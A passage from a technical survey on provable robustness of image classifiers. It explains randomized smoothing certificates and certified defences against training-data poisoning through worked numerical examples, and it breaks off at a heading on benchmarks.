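where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the boundary is 0.64 away. An attack of length 0.3 leaves A with at least 75% of the vote, and no attack shorter than 0.64 can reduce it to half. With more than two labels, the same argument shows that a rival's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The two bounds meet at d = R.

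The vote shares alone are not enough to certify a larger radius, because the real classifier might be the worst one consistent with them. A linear classifier with two labels is that worst case. Smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged, and the formula returns the input's exact distance to the boundary, which was 4 in the example with w = (3, 4).

For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Suppose the input is a single number, σ = 1, and f returns B between −0.6 and 0.6 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, A wins with 55% of the vote, and the theorem certifies a radius of about 0.12. But moving x in either direction only reduces B's share, so A wins everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the gap can be arbitrarily large. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses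 the slope of the vote share at x as well as the share itself. In this example the slope at 0 is zero, which rules out a flat boundary, because a flat boundary would make A's share fall as steeply as possible.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius from Lipschitz continuity. Let p_c(x) be the share of label c at x, and define

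h_c(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p_c(x))

For any f, h_c has Lipschitz constant 1, so an attack of length d can lower h_A by at most d and raise h_B by at most d. To change the winner, the attack must close the gap between them, so d must be at least half of h_A(x) − h_B(x), which is R. Averaging over noise provides the small Lipschitz constant that the networks in the previous section had to obtain by constraining their layers. If the base function is also Lipschitz, it cannot jump from 0 to 1 at a boundary, and *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) shows that the certificate can then be stronger.

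An earlier proof came from differential privacy, a framework that limits how much any one record in a database can affect the result of a randomized computation. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Suppose that, for any two inputs within the permitted distance, the probability of any outcome on one is at most k times its probability on the other, plus a small amount s. If the top label has an average score of a, an attack can lower it to no less than (a − s)/k. A rival with an average score of b can rise to no more than kb + s. The prediction is therefore safe if

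a > k²b + (1 + k)s

With k = 1.5, s = 0.01 and a rival label at 0.2, the top label needs an average score above 0.475. For Gaussian noise, this argument gives much smaller radii than the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. But it also works when the defender adds the noise at an inner layer of the network, because any computation on a private result keeps the privacy guarantee. The layers before the noise must magnify changes by no more than a known amount.

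### Estimating the vote

Cohen and colleagues estimate the vote shares from samples and certify an input in four steps:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies, typically 100, and note the most common label.
2. Run f on many new copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the label's true share, with a chance of at most α that the bound is too high.
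4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a label picked for its high count in one sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample. The usual bound, the Clopper-Pearson bound, comes from the exact binomial distribution, so it is valid for any number of copies. With α = 0.001, about 90,300 votes out of 100,000 are enough to establish that pA is at least 0.9. If 1,000 copies gave the same percentage, the bound would be about 0.87, and the radius at σ = 0.5 would fall from 0.64 to 0.56.

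Large radii need far more copies. If the true share is p, the chance that all n copies agree is pⁿ, so even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least α^(1/n). This puts a ceiling on the radius:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on pA | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |

At σ = 0.5, a defender with 100,000 noisy copies of an input cannot certify a radius above about 1.9. This ceiling applies even to a classifier that returns the same label for every input and therefore has an infinite true radius.

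Each noisy copy of the input requires a full run of the model. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input. In its tests with 100,000 copies, certification on data-centre hardware took about 10 seconds for a 32-by-32 image and two minutes for a larger photograph. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, one small network took more than 11 minutes per image. The runs are independent, so a defender with enough hardware can do many at once.

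Lin and colleagues propose a shortcut that was up to 494 times faster on the Raspberry Pi. They run the network once on the clean input, approximate how noise would change its scores, and draw their samples from that approximation. But their confidence bound applies only to the approximation, and they don't account for the difference between it and the real vote when they compute the radius. Their method therefore estimates the certified radius without the proof that sampling the model provides.

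Finding the winning label takes much less computation than certifying a radius. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet photographs, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and a certificate took 110 seconds. The prediction procedure tests whether the leading label is significantly ahead of the runner-up and abstains if it isn't. It abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000.

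No attack inside the certified radius can change the true winner, but one just short of that radius may shrink the winner's lead so much that the sample cannot settle the vote and the system abstains. A defender can guard against this by certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear majority. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, label A keeps more than half of the vote up to a distance of 0.64, and at least 60% up to 0.51.

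### What the base classifier needs

As with any voting method, the guarantee covers the vote g and not the base classifier f. The two can disagree even on an unaltered input. In the example with a single number, f returns B at x = 0, but g returns A.

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy inputs correctly. The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and σ = 0.5, its typical length is 0.5 × √3072, or about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64 in the first example. A network trained only on clean images has not been trained to handle such noise, so its votes are spread across classes. Lin and colleagues found that smoothing such networks produced almost no certificates. The standard remedy is to train f on images with Gaussian noise at the same σ as in certification.

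For a fixed vote, doubling σ doubles the radius, but the added noise also obscures more of the image and weakens the majority. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise. A 224-by-224 version of a picture has 16 pixels for each one in a 56-by-56 version, and averaging 16 noisy pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger version can tolerate about four times as much. Its radius can then be about four times as large, but the same visible change to the picture also has four times the l2 length at the higher resolution.

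Salman and colleagues improved the base classifier with adversarial training. They searched for the change to a training image that most reduces the correct label's average score over noisy copies, then trained f on noisy copies of the altered image. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks f itself instead of this average, gave noticeably weaker certificates after smoothing. The training method is a heuristic and provides no guarantee by itself, but the theorem and the sampling procedure still apply to the resulting network.

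Denoised smoothing makes it possible to use a classifier that has never seen noise. A separate network, the denoiser, first cleans up each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result:

f(x + η) = classifier(denoiser(x + η))

The denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier f. Neither has to be robust or have its own guarantee, since the theorem allows any f. If the denoiser works badly, the majority and the radius both shrink, but the certificate remains valid. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) presents the approach as a practical way to avoid training a model from scratch.

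In 2023, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used diffusion models as denoisers. These image generators are trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little Gaussian noise at a time. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) take the same approach in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, applying a single denoising step to each noisy copy and passing the result to an image classifier. They use published models for both the denoiser and the classifier. For ImageNet, the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, so most of each model run goes into removing noise. Training the classifier a little further on denoised images can strengthen the vote.

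### Noise for other kinds of change

Gaussian noise suits the l2 norm. Cohen and colleagues proved that, if the vote shares are all one knows about f, the set of changes that Gaussian noise certifies is exactly an l2 ball. Other noise distributions suit other norms, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) lists the radii for several. Two of the l1 radii have short proofs.

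Uniform noise moves each number by a random amount between −λ and λ, so the noisy copies of x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If an attacker changes one number by t, the cube shifts and a fraction t/(2λ) of it leaves the old cube. Over all the numbers, the fraction that leaves is at most the l1 length of the attack divided by 2λ. The winner's share cannot fall by more than this, so it stays above one half for every attack with an l1 length below

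2λ(pA − 1/2)

Laplace noise has a density proportional to e^(−|t|/λ) for each number. Shifting the input by an l1 distance d multiplies the density at any point by at most e^(d/λ), so the total share of the other labels grows by at most that factor. It stays below one half as long as d is less than

−λ log(2(1 − pA))

This bound on the density is the differential-privacy condition of Lecuyer and colleagues, with k = e^(d/λ) and s = 0.

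The best noise for l1 attacks depends on pA. Gaussian noise is an option because its l2 certificate also covers the l1 ball of the same radius, since a change's l1 length is never smaller than its l2 length. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for each distribution and pA = 0.9, uniform noise certifies an l1 radius of 0.69, Gaussian noise 0.64 and Laplace noise 0.57. With pA = 0.99 the order reverses, with radii of 0.85, 1.16 and 1.38. The same network may also have a different pA under each kind of noise. For l-infinity attacks, Gaussian noise certifies a radius of only R divided by the square root of the number of input dimensions, the same loss as for other l2 certificates.

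An l0 attack changes only a few pixels but may change them completely, as a sticker does. Small additive noise cannot hide such a change, but blanking out pixels at random can. Lecuyer and colleagues note that the standard definition of differential privacy fits this case, since it is based on the number of records that differ between two databases. Suppose each pixel has a 5% chance of being kept in each noisy copy. An attack on five pixels has no effect on the copies that blank all five, which are 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the copies. The attack can therefore change the winner's share of the vote by at most 23 percentage points, so a class with 90% of the vote keeps its majority. The same calculation certifies up to nine changed pixels, but f has to recognize the image from about one pixel in 20.

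Hong and colleagues give each pixel its own noise level, for example less at the centre of an image than at the edges. The certified region is then an ellipsoid that extends further in directions with more noise. With two inputs, noise levels of 0.25 and 1, and pA = 0.9, it extends 0.32 in one direction and 1.28 in the other. The certified l2 radius is 0.32, because an attacker can choose the direction. Hong and colleagues also report a measure based on the geometric mean of the noise levels, which would be 0.64 here. This measure reflects the region's volume and doesn't guarantee protection against every attack of length 0.64.

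### Noise that varies with the input

The best σ differs from image to image. An easily recognized object may still win a large majority of the votes under heavy noise, while fine detail survives only light noise. Using one σ for all inputs therefore favours either small radii or large ones. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies, for example, the system cannot certify any radius above 0.8.

The usual proof compares two noise distributions of the same shape, so it fails if the noise level σ depends on the input. If the system uses σ = 0.25 at x but σ = 1 at the attacked input x′, the vote at x gives no information about the vote at x′ under the heavier noise. An attacker could look for a small change to the input that makes the system switch noise levels.

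Hong and colleagues also generate a noise pattern for each image, and their proof keeps that pattern fixed for every altered version of the image. Their theorem is correct for a classifier that does this. But a deployed system receives only the altered image and would compute its noise pattern from that, so the certificate does not cover the system's behaviour under attack. Other researchers stored a noise level for each region of the input space as new inputs arrived. This keeps σ constant within a region, but predictions then depend on which inputs came earlier, and the system cannot process inputs in parallel.

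Sun and colleagues proved that σ only has to be constant near the input. If σ is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and the ordinary theorem with that σ gives a radius R_c, then the prediction is stable within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. The proof uses the Lipschitz argument, which still applies because each h_c is the same function inside that region as in a system with one fixed noise level, and so changes by at most the distance moved. Earlier work had shown that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma allow σ to vary only slightly.

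The system must then prove that σ is constant nearby. Sun and colleagues turn this into a second classification problem. A separate network chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and they smooth this network too, using the same noise level for all inputs. A certificate that its choice is stable within R_σ establishes the condition the theorem requires. The system then classifies the image with the chosen σ and certifies the label as usual.

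Both certificates come from sampling, so either can be wrong. If the label's certificate is wrong with probability at most α and the noise level's with probability at most β, the combined guarantee fails with probability at most α + β, even if the two failures are related. To keep the total at 0.001, Sun and colleagues can allow 0.0005 for each, which lowers both confidence bounds slightly. In one of their examples, with 100,000 copies, σ = 1 and a vote share of 0.8, this reduces the radius from 0.8277 to 0.8267.

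The other drawbacks are larger. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1 on one graphics card, and an unstable choice of σ limits the final radius however strong the vote for the label. Before training the network that chooses σ, Sun and colleagues also had to estimate a radius for each training image at every noise level on the list, which took about 42 hours on 128 graphics cards for ImageNet. They translated their theorems and proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

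## Proofs against corrupted training data

The proofs discussed so far take a trained model and vary its input. Poisoning changes the training data, so a certificate has to cover every classifier that the permitted changes to the dataset could produce. Most methods avoid examining those classifiers individually by using a vote in which a bad example can influence only some of the voters. A smaller group of methods follows a single training run and bounds the parameters it could produce.

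Steinhardt, Koh and Liang began this line of work in 2017 with a bound on average test loss. Most later methods certify one prediction at a time. Rosenfeld (2020) argues in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that certifying individual predictions is preferable for sensitive decisions, such as loans or parole, where it matters that nobody could have forced the outcome by tampering with the data.

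### Partition voting

Partition voting trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and returns the label that most of them choose. Levine and Feizi proved the basic certificate. Inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, and therefore one model and at most one vote. The proof holds even if that model switches to whatever label the attacker wants.

Suppose 50 models vote on an image, with 32 votes for label A, 11 for label B and 7 for other labels. Each model that switches from A to B reduces A's lead by two. After ten switches A still leads by 22 to 21, but an eleventh reverses the result. The certificate therefore covers 10 insertions or deletions. In general, if n_A is the winner's vote count, the certificate covers

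m = ⌊(n_A − max(n_B + t_B)) / 2⌋

changes. The maximum is over every other label B, and the brackets mean rounding down. The term t_B is 1 if B would win a tie with A and 0 otherwise. Levine and Feizi number the labels and give ties to the lower number. With a vote of 32 to 12, ten switches produce a tie at 22, so the certificate covers 10 changes if A wins ties and 9 if it does not.

Since a replacement counts as a deletion and an insertion, a certificate for 10 changes covers only 5 replacements. The certificate can be larger if the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then assign each image to a part without using its label, so a relabelled example stays in the same part and affects only one vote. Every model can also learn from all the images, as long as it uses only the labels in its own part. Levine and Feizi do this by learning features from the unlabelled images once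 and sharing them among the models.

The rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on that example. If the defender assigned examples by their position in a list, inserting one at the top would shift all the others and could change every model. Levine and Feizi assign each image by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. An attacker who knows this rule can choose which part each bad example goes to, but the proof already allows for that.

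The models must also be completely separate. Image models usually rescale their inputs using the average brightness of the training data. If the defender computes that average over the whole dataset, one bad example affects every model and the proof fails. Levine and Feizi found this flaw in their borrowed training code and computed the averages separately for each part of the data.

A vote among k models can never certify a prediction against more than k/2 changes to the training data, so certifying against many changes requires many models, each trained on a small share of the data. Splitting 50,000 examples among 1,000 models, for instance, gives each model only 50. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes the upper end, where the defender may have to train and store thousands of models, run all of them for each prediction, and collect thousands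 of times more data than one classifier needs.

### Getting more from the same votes

In the vote of 32 to 11, seven models chose neither A nor B, so the count does not include which of the two they scored higher. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the two leading labels, in which each model votes for the one it scores higher. If six of the seven models score A higher, the second round is 38 to 12. An attacker then has to switch at least 13 models to change the second round's result, compared with 11 in the original vote.

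A second round also gives the attacker more ways to win. The attacker can push A out of the top two in the first round. If all seven remaining votes went to a label C, this would take 16 switches, enough to lift both B and C above A. The attacker can also replace B with a label that can more easily be made to beat A, which can mean taking votes away from B. Rezaei and colleagues bound the amount of poisoning each route requires and certify the smallest bound.

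Another improvement uses overlapping training sets. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the data into k × d small parts and copies each part into d of k × d training sets. Each model still trains on 1/k of the data. Each bad example now reaches d models, but the extra models provide more information about how much damage it can do.

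Suppose k and d are both 50, so there are 2,500 models, and the vote is 1,600 for A to 550 for B, the same proportions as before. One bad example can change 50 votes. If all 50 were for A, switching them to B would shrink A's lead by 100, so A's lead of 1,050 would withstand 10 bad examples. If the 50 instead split like the rest, with 32 for A, 11 for B and 7 for other labels, switching them all to B would shrink the lead by two for each of the 32 and one for each of the 7, or 71 in total. The lead would then withstand 14 bad examples.

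In practice, the vote split varies between groups of models, and an attacker would choose the groups that favour A most, so the certificate adds up the damage from the m worst groups. Wang and colleagues show that, for the same votes, their bound is never weaker than one that assumes the maximum damage from each bad example. Their method requires training d times as many models.

### Bagging

As d grows, this scheme approaches one in which each model trains on a random sample of the data. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is an older technique of this kind. It trains each model on a "bag" of examples drawn at random with replacement, so the same example can appear more than once. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a certificate for bagging that works with any training method.

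If an attacker may replace 50 of a dataset's 50,000 examples, each draw avoids the replaced examples with probability 0.999. A bag of 500 draws is therefore clean with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. Each bag from the clean dataset can be matched with the bag that the same draws would produce from the corrupted one. In 61% of cases the two bags are identical, so they lead to the same votes. In the worst case, the other 39% all switch from A to B. A's share of the vote then falls by 0.39 and B's rises by the same amount, so A still wins if its original lead was above about 0.79.

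This argument uses the total variation distance between the two ways of drawing bags, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For attacks that replace training examples, the resulting guarantee cannot be improved without further assumptions. Jia and colleagues prove that for any attack larger than the guarantee covers, some training method consistent with the observed votes would let the attack succeed or force a tie.

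Insertions and deletions require smaller leads. If the attacker deletes 50 examples, the bags that contained them can no longer occur. In the worst case all of these bags voted for A, and removing them lowers A's lead by 0.39. No bag switches to B, so a lead above 0.39 is enough. If the attacker inserts 50 examples, about 61% of the new bags contain none of them and vote in the old proportions, while the rest may all vote for B. A then needs a lead above 0.65.

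Smaller bags are more likely to contain no corrupted examples. With bags of 100, that probability rises to 0.90 and the lead needed against replacements falls to 0.19, but each model then learns from only 100 examples.

Partition voting uses a fixed number of models, so the defender can count every vote. Bagging has 50,000⁵⁰⁰ possible bags in this example, so the defender trains a sample of models and computes confidence bounds on the vote shares, as in randomized smoothing. The certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence. In randomized smoothing, the defender can draw fresh noise for each input, but training new models for each input would take far too much computation, so bagging uses the same models for all of them. Wang and colleagues object that the stated confidence applies to a test set of fixed size, whereas an online service may face an unlimited number of inputs, and the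 chance of a false certificate grows with the number of inputs.

### Noise on the training data

Bagging proofs assume that the attacker controls the vote of any model whose bag contains a corrupted example. If the attacker can make only small changes to each example, adding noise may hide some of them. Randomized smoothing works for any base function, including an entire training run, so Rosenfeld proposed training classifiers on noisy copies of the training set and taking a vote among them.

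Rosenfeld's own example protects against changed labels. With two possible labels, the defender might flip each training label at random with probability 0.4. If an attacker changes r labels, the probability of getting any particular list of noisy labels rises by a factor of at most (0.6/0.4)ʳ, or 1.5ʳ. If label B wins with probability 0.001 before the attack, its probability of winning stays below one half for up to 15 changed labels.

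Estimating that probability by sampling would mean training a new classifier for each random draw of the labels. Rosenfeld avoids this by fixing the features of each image and fitting a linear classifier to them by least squares. The prediction for a given test input then depends on the training labels only through a weighted sum, and the defender can compute the weights in advance. When the labels are random, the terms of this sum are independent, so the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits the chance that the sum falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

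The resulting certificate is deterministic and can be much larger. If the Chernoff bound shows that B wins with probability at most one in a million, the certificate covers 32 changed labels. Establishing a probability that small by sampling would take about seven million classifiers. The features must come from a source that the changed labels cannot affect, such as training on unlabelled images.

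RAB, a method by Weber and colleagues, instead adds Gaussian noise to the features of every training image and to the test input. It treats the whole training set and the test image as one long input, so that the smoothing theorem for l2 distance applies. The certified radius must then cover the combined change to all the images, which can be large. If an attacker moves 50 images by a distance of 0.5 each, the combined change has length 0.5 × √50, or about 3.5. A label with 90% of the vote has a certified radius of 1.28σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so σ would have to be about 2.8, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Rose and Oprea note that the noise RAB needs against large attacks would ruin the models' predictions.

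BagFlip combines the two ideas by drawing a bag and then randomly replacing some of the feature values and labels in it. A corrupted example in the bag does less damage on average because the noise may overwrite what the attacker changed. The method suits defending against attackers who are limited in the number of values they can change, as measured by the l0 norm. Because it uses the same noise for features and labels, it can certify against changed labels only if features and labels have the same number of possible values. It cannot do so for black-and-white images with ten labels, for example, because each pixel has only two possible values.

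### Combining the budgets

Each of these certificates came from a separate proof for one kind of noise and one kind of attacker. Rose and Oprea replace these proofs with a general procedure that covers all four budgets in their threat model, which limit the number of training examples changed and the changes to their features, their labels and the test input. The defender draws a bag, adds noise to its features and labels, adds noise to the test input, and trains a model. The defender repeats this many times, and the models' predictions are the votes.

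The proof measures how much an attack can alter the distribution of these noisy datasets and inputs. An f-divergence compares two distributions P and Q by averaging a function of the ratio of their densities:

D_f(P ‖ Q) = average over Q of f(P/Q)

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance. Another choice, the hockey-stick divergence, measures how far P exceeds a chosen multiple of Q.

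To certify a prediction, the defender first finds a bound τ on the divergence that any permitted attack can cause. Training and voting cannot increase a divergence, so τ also bounds the divergence between the vote shares before and after the attack. The defender then finds the smallest lead that label A could have after the attack, given that bound. This search is easy because it involves only three numbers: the shares of A, of B and of all other labels together. With total variation, A can lose at most τ and B can gain at most τ, so A needs a lead above 2τ before the attack.

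Computing τ looks hard because there are so many possible bags. Rose and Oprea again match each bag with its corrupted counterpart, and use the fact that the divergence between two mixtures is at most the average divergence between their matched components. For a matched pair, the bound depends only on s, the number of corrupted examples in the bag. This leaves 501 cases for bags of 500:

τ = sum over s of P(s) × δ(ε√s/σ), where δ(r) = 2Φ(r/2) − 1

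Here P(s) is the probability that a bag contains s corrupted examples, ε is the maximum l2 norm of each change, σ is the noise level, and δ is the total variation distance between two Gaussian distributions whose means are r standard deviations apart.

In the earlier example, with 50 corrupted examples among 50,000 and bags of 500, let ε and σ both be 0.5. A bag contains no corrupted examples with probability 0.61, one with probability 0.30 and two with probability 0.08. The corresponding values of δ are 0, 0.38 and 0.52. Adding the rarer cases gives a τ of about 0.16, so A needs a lead of only 0.33, compared with 0.79 for bagging alone. If ε is very large, each δ other than the first approaches 1 and the required lead returns to 0.79. This comparison leaves out a drawback of the noise, which is that models trained on noisy images tend to vote less decisively.

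In a backdoor attack, the attacker can also alter the test input. If the limit on that change is 0.5 as well, the distance ε√s becomes √(ε²s + 0.5²), and the required lead rises from 0.33 to 0.89. The increase is large because every model receives the altered test input, whereas most bags contain no corrupted examples. The guarantee applies only to triggers with a small l2 norm. A coloured square of three by three pixels can have a norm of up to √27, or 5.2, about ten times the limit in this example.

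Total variation is the simplest choice of divergence but not always the tightest. With hockey-stick divergences, Rose and Oprea recover the exact certificates of BagFlip and, for replacements, those of Jia and colleagues. The vote shares are estimated from a sample of trained models, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. It covers attackers who replace examples, but not those who insert or delete them. Rose and Oprea say they don't yet understand how best to divide the protection between smaller bags and stronger noise.

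### Differentially private training

Differential privacy, which Lecuyer and colleagues applied to the pixels of an image, also gives a certificate when applied to training examples. A private training procedure includes enough randomness, for instance in each parameter update, that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, where ε is the privacy parameter and not a distance. Without the allowance, m changes multiply the probability by at most e^(mε). If ε is 0.1 and the wrong label of two has a 10% chance of winning, that chance stays below one half for up to 16 changes. The guarantee concerns probabilities over the random choices in training, so a defender must train many private models to estimate them, and a single deployed model may still predict the wrong label. Early work used the idea to bound overall accuracy, and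 later work extended it to single predictions. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) criticizes these certificates as conservative and notes that the added noise can reduce ordinary accuracy.

### Following one training run

Voting methods change how a system learns by replacing one model with many. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies an ordinary training run, which repeatedly takes a batch of examples and moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss. The method keeps a range for each parameter that contains every value it could have after any permitted change to the data, and updates the ranges at every step.

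A model with one parameter shows how this works. Let the model predict the number θ for every input, with a loss of ½(θ − y)² on an example with label y. The data consist of two examples with label 1, and an attacker may move one of the labels by up to 0.5, so the average label lies between 0.75 and 1.25. Training starts at θ = 0 and subtracts half the average gradient at each step:

θ ← θ − 0.5 × (θ − average label)

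On clean data, θ is 0.5 after one step and 0.75 after two. With the attacker, the first gradient lies between −1.25 and −0.75, so θ lies between 0.375 and 0.625 after one step. At the second step, interval arithmetic puts the gradient between −0.875 and −0.125, and θ between 0.44 and 1.06.

The second range is valid but too wide, because the attacker can reach only values between 0.56 and 0.94. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of θ in the update as unrelated and lets the attacker choose a different label at each step. The same loss of information made interval bounds loose for trained networks, but here it builds up over training steps as well as layers. After ten steps, the computed range in this example is about 28 wide, while the true range is just under 0.5 wide.

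After training, the defender checks that the property of interest holds for all parameters within the final ranges. To certify one prediction, the defender passes the ranges through the network, much as interval bound propagation does, and checks that the right label always scores highest. The same ranges can bound the number of errors on a test set. To tighten the bounds, Sosnin and colleagues replace the separate ranges with polytopes, which record how the parameters vary together, or with mixed-integer constraints. Both take more computation. The method is deterministic and sound but incomplete.

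The more recent mixed-integer formulation by Sosnin and colleagues eliminates the looseness. It describes the attack, every training step and the final test in one optimisation problem. The binary variable sᵢ is 1 if the attacker changes training example i, and these variables can add up to at most m, the attacker's budget. For a feature x with limit ε, the altered value must lie between x − εsᵢ and x + εsᵢ, so it stays at x when sᵢ is 0. Every training step that uses an example must use the same altered version of it. In the one-parameter model, this gives the exact range, 0.56 to 0.94.

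The problem is harder than verifying a trained network because the weights are also unknown, so multiplying a weight by a neuron's value means multiplying two unknowns. Each ReLU also needs an on/off variable for every example at every training step, so the problem grows with the length of training.

The solver searches for working attacks while computing an upper bound on the harm any attack could do, which serves as the certificate. If the best attack found reaches that bound, it is provably the worst possible. If the solver runs out of time first, the bound still holds but may be loose. To find strong attacks quickly, Sosnin and colleagues also retrain many copies of the model with different sets of changed examples and give the solver the strongest attack they find. So far they have used the method only on small linear models.

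Taheri and colleagues borrow a tool from control theory, where engineers prove that a system such as an aircraft never enters a dangerous state. The state here is the list of parameters, and a state is unsafe if the model's test accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount. A barrier certificate is a function B of the parameters with three properties:

- B is at most zero at every permitted starting point.
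- B is above zero at every unsafe state.
- If B is at most zero before a training step, it is still at most zero afterwards, whatever permitted poisoning occurs.

A run that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state. Finding such a function by hand is infeasible for a real network, so Taheri and colleagues train a second neural network to act as B. They train the original network many times on data poisoned to different degrees, fit B to the results, and check the three properties on fresh runs.

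This check establishes less than the three properties would. If N independent fresh runs all pass, then with confidence 1 − β, the probability that another such run fails is at most p, provided that N is at least ln β / ln(1 − p). For 99.9% confidence and p = 1%, that takes 688 runs. But the 1% applies to runs drawn in the same way as the sample, whereas an attacker would look for poisoned data that cause a failure. The method therefore does not prove robustness against every permitted attack, as a certificate in the strict sense would. Taheri and Zamani's *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* extends the approach to training with random steps, again with a probabilistic guarantee.

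### What the proofs hold fixed

The methods differ in what must stay the same between the dataset in hand and the altered ones that the proof covers:

| Method | What the attacker may do | What stays fixed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | Insert or delete examples | Assignment rule, random seeds | Deterministic |
| Bagging | Insert, delete or replace examples | Training method, bag size | Stated confidence |
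| Label noise with a linear model | Change labels | Features | Deterministic |
| Rose and Oprea's framework | Replace examples and alter the test input, within limits | Dataset size, training method, noise | Stated confidence |
| Private training | Change a number of examples | Training method, privacy level | Bounds probabilities over random training choices |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Alter, remove or replace examples | Starting parameters, data order, training settings | Deterministic, often loose |
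| Exact mixed-integer formulation | Alter or replace examples | Starting parameters, data order, training settings | Deterministic, exact if the solver finishes |
| Barrier certificates | Move the features of any number of examples, up to a distance | Training method, reference accuracy | Probable for runs like those sampled |

A certificate that fixes the starting parameters and data order applies to one run only, so the owner needs a new proof after retraining with another seed, even if the data have not changed. Sosnin and colleagues note that Abstract Gradient Training could allow these choices to vary, but that this would require more computation and loosen the bounds. Bagging and private training average over random choices, so their guarantees do not depend on one seed, but the defender must estimate that average.

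### The dataset as received

A defender computes a certificate from the dataset in hand, which may already contain poison. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) accounts for this by defining a certifying learner as one whose guarantees hold for a specific dataset and specific random choices. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) instead starts from the clean dataset, with a guarantee that training on a poisoned version gives the same label. Researchers can test this directly because they begin with a benchmark dataset that they take to be clean, which a defender usually doesn't have.

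When the measure of change is symmetric, a certificate for m changes still guarantees the clean prediction if the received dataset contains at most m. If it contains more, the certificate remains true but no longer guarantees that the prediction matches the one from clean data. Suppose that, on clean data, 50 models would give the correct label A the vote of 32 to 11 over B from the earlier example. An attacker inserts 30 bad examples, each of which switches one model from A to B. The vote is now 41 for B and 2 for A, with 7 for other labels. A defender who sees only the received data would compute a certificate for B that covers at least 16 changes, more than the 10 that protected A on clean data. The two certificates do not contradict each other, because the clean dataset is 30 deletions away from the received one.

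A large certificate is therefore not evidence that the data are clean. The owner has to use knowledge of how the data were collected to limit how many examples could be poisoned. If each account can contribute five examples and the owner is confident that at most two accounts are malicious, a certificate for 10 deletions is enough. It would not be enough if 20 accounts might be malicious, because they could contribute 100 examples.

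When the measure is not symmetric, the certificate must cover the change from the received dataset to the clean one. If an attacker has inserted examples, that change consists of deletions, so the defender needs a certificate against deletions, not insertions. In the bagging example, this lowers the required lead from 0.65 to 0.39. A certificate that covers only replacements would not apply, because the clean dataset and the received one differ in size.

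Barrier certificates depend on a clean reference in another way, because they define harm as a drop from the accuracy that clean training would give. Taheri and colleagues suggest that a defender without clean data can use a required level of accuracy as the reference. The guarantee then covers whether the model is accurate enough for its purpose rather than how much accuracy the attack has removed.

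Sometimes a defender knows that part of the dataset is clean, for example because trusted staff collected it. In partition voting, every model could train on all the trusted examples and its own share of the rest, and a bad example would still affect only one vote. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies how to use this knowledge when training sets are selected at random, including cases where the attacker can corrupt only certain classes. In this setting, if the trusted examples come from only some classes, adding all of them to every training set unbalances the sets, which makes the individual models less accurate and the certificates from their vote smaller.

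## Measured evasion robustness: benchmarks and verifier competitions

Researchers measure certified robustness to evasion in two main ways. Those who design robust classifiers report certified accuracy on a standard test set, usually CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Those who build verifiers run them on a shared collection of trained networks and count how many properties each program proves or refutes.

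### Smoothed classifiers

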